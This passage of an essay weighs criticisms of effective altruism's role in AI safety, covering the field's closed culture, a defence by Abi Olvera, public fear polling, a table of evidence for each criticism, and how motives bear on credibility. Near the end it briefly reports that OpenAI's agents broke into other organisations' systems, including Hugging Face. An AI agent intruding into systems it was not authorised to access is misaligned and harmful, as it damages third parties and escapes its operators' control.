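The best defence of working this way is speed, but the need for speed is a reason to get criticism faster and doesn't explain why the critics should come from the same few buildings. Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review at universities also has its own problems, since overworked academics increasingly leave it to ChatGPT. Outsiders are less hostile than they were, and Saphra now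 calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

The blogger Venkatesh Rao has known people in the movement for nearly twenty years, counts many as friends, and doesn't think their aims are generally bad. In Rao (2026), *EA Safety*, he objects that they express uncertainty well within a model but rarely doubt the model itself. An effective altruist might lower her estimate of some danger from 80% to 60% without asking whether another culture or moral tradition would see something that no probability can capture. Rao calls this style of moral reasoning "totalizing" and thinks it becomes dangerous when combined with a strong urge to act. The movement has some protection against this, such as 80,000 Hours' advice to look for actions that several moral perspectives support. Rao would probably answer that its members still choose the perspectives and decide how to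 weigh them.

The culture can drive away people who share the worry. One reader of Transformer, who called themselves a "normie", wrote that if you join these organisations without accepting the "doom thinking", "you're made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another described outsiders who take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, then find the culture closed to them. Both comments are anonymous, and nobody has counted such people, but the accounts fit what experienced professionals said about the field's "gates and keys and locks". Making many people feel stupid would hurt a movement that wants millions of voters on its side.

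### A wider movement and a wider worry

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has been involved in effective altruism since 2017, thinks outsiders are judging the movement by its loudest members. Olvera (2026), *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists work that rarely makes the news, such as getting lead out of paint, testing sewage for new diseases and helping to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. Most people she knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity, computer chips and export controls. She also thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

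This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes every effective altruist predicts catastrophe. It's less persuasive about influence, because a loud minority can still shape what the public hears. Olvera is also describing her own circle, which may be more moderate than others.

The worry has spread far beyond the movement. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and says anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration began its attacks. Effective altruists may have started some of this fear, but most people who now share it have no ties to the movement.

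The evidence that would settle a dispute about motives is different from the evidence that would settle one about effects.

| Criticism | Mainly about | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms lose out | Effects | Universities or funders cut work on bias after AI safety money arrives | Both kinds of work grow, even where the budget is fixed |
| Charity is a bait | Motives | Recruiters' private messages show that they hid their priorities | Newcomers heard about AI before they gave any time or money |
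| The alarm is a staged campaign | Motives | Campaigners knowingly made false claims or hid their funders | People with no ties to the movement reach the same conclusions |
| The field is closed | Effects | Outsiders keep finding errors that insiders missed | Outside reviewers who don't know the authors rate the work highly |

None of this evidence would show whether AI is dangerous. If a builder who wants the repair contract reports a crack in a bridge, the council still has to inspect the bridge. Singer argues that effective altruists have been right about AI so far, since they warned a decade ago that it might not do what people want, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody has to trust an effective altruist to believe these break-ins happened. They are good evidence that AI might not do what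 people want, but much weaker evidence that it will kill everyone.

Motives matter more when listeners can't check a claim themselves. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His admission has some credibility because it embarrassed his employer. By contrast, Olvera suspects, based only on conversations, that many people who sound sure of doom privately think it less likely and "convey certainty to spur action". If she is right, they are risking their credibility for very little benefit, since the health experiments found no sign that making a frightening message more frightening makes people more likely to act.
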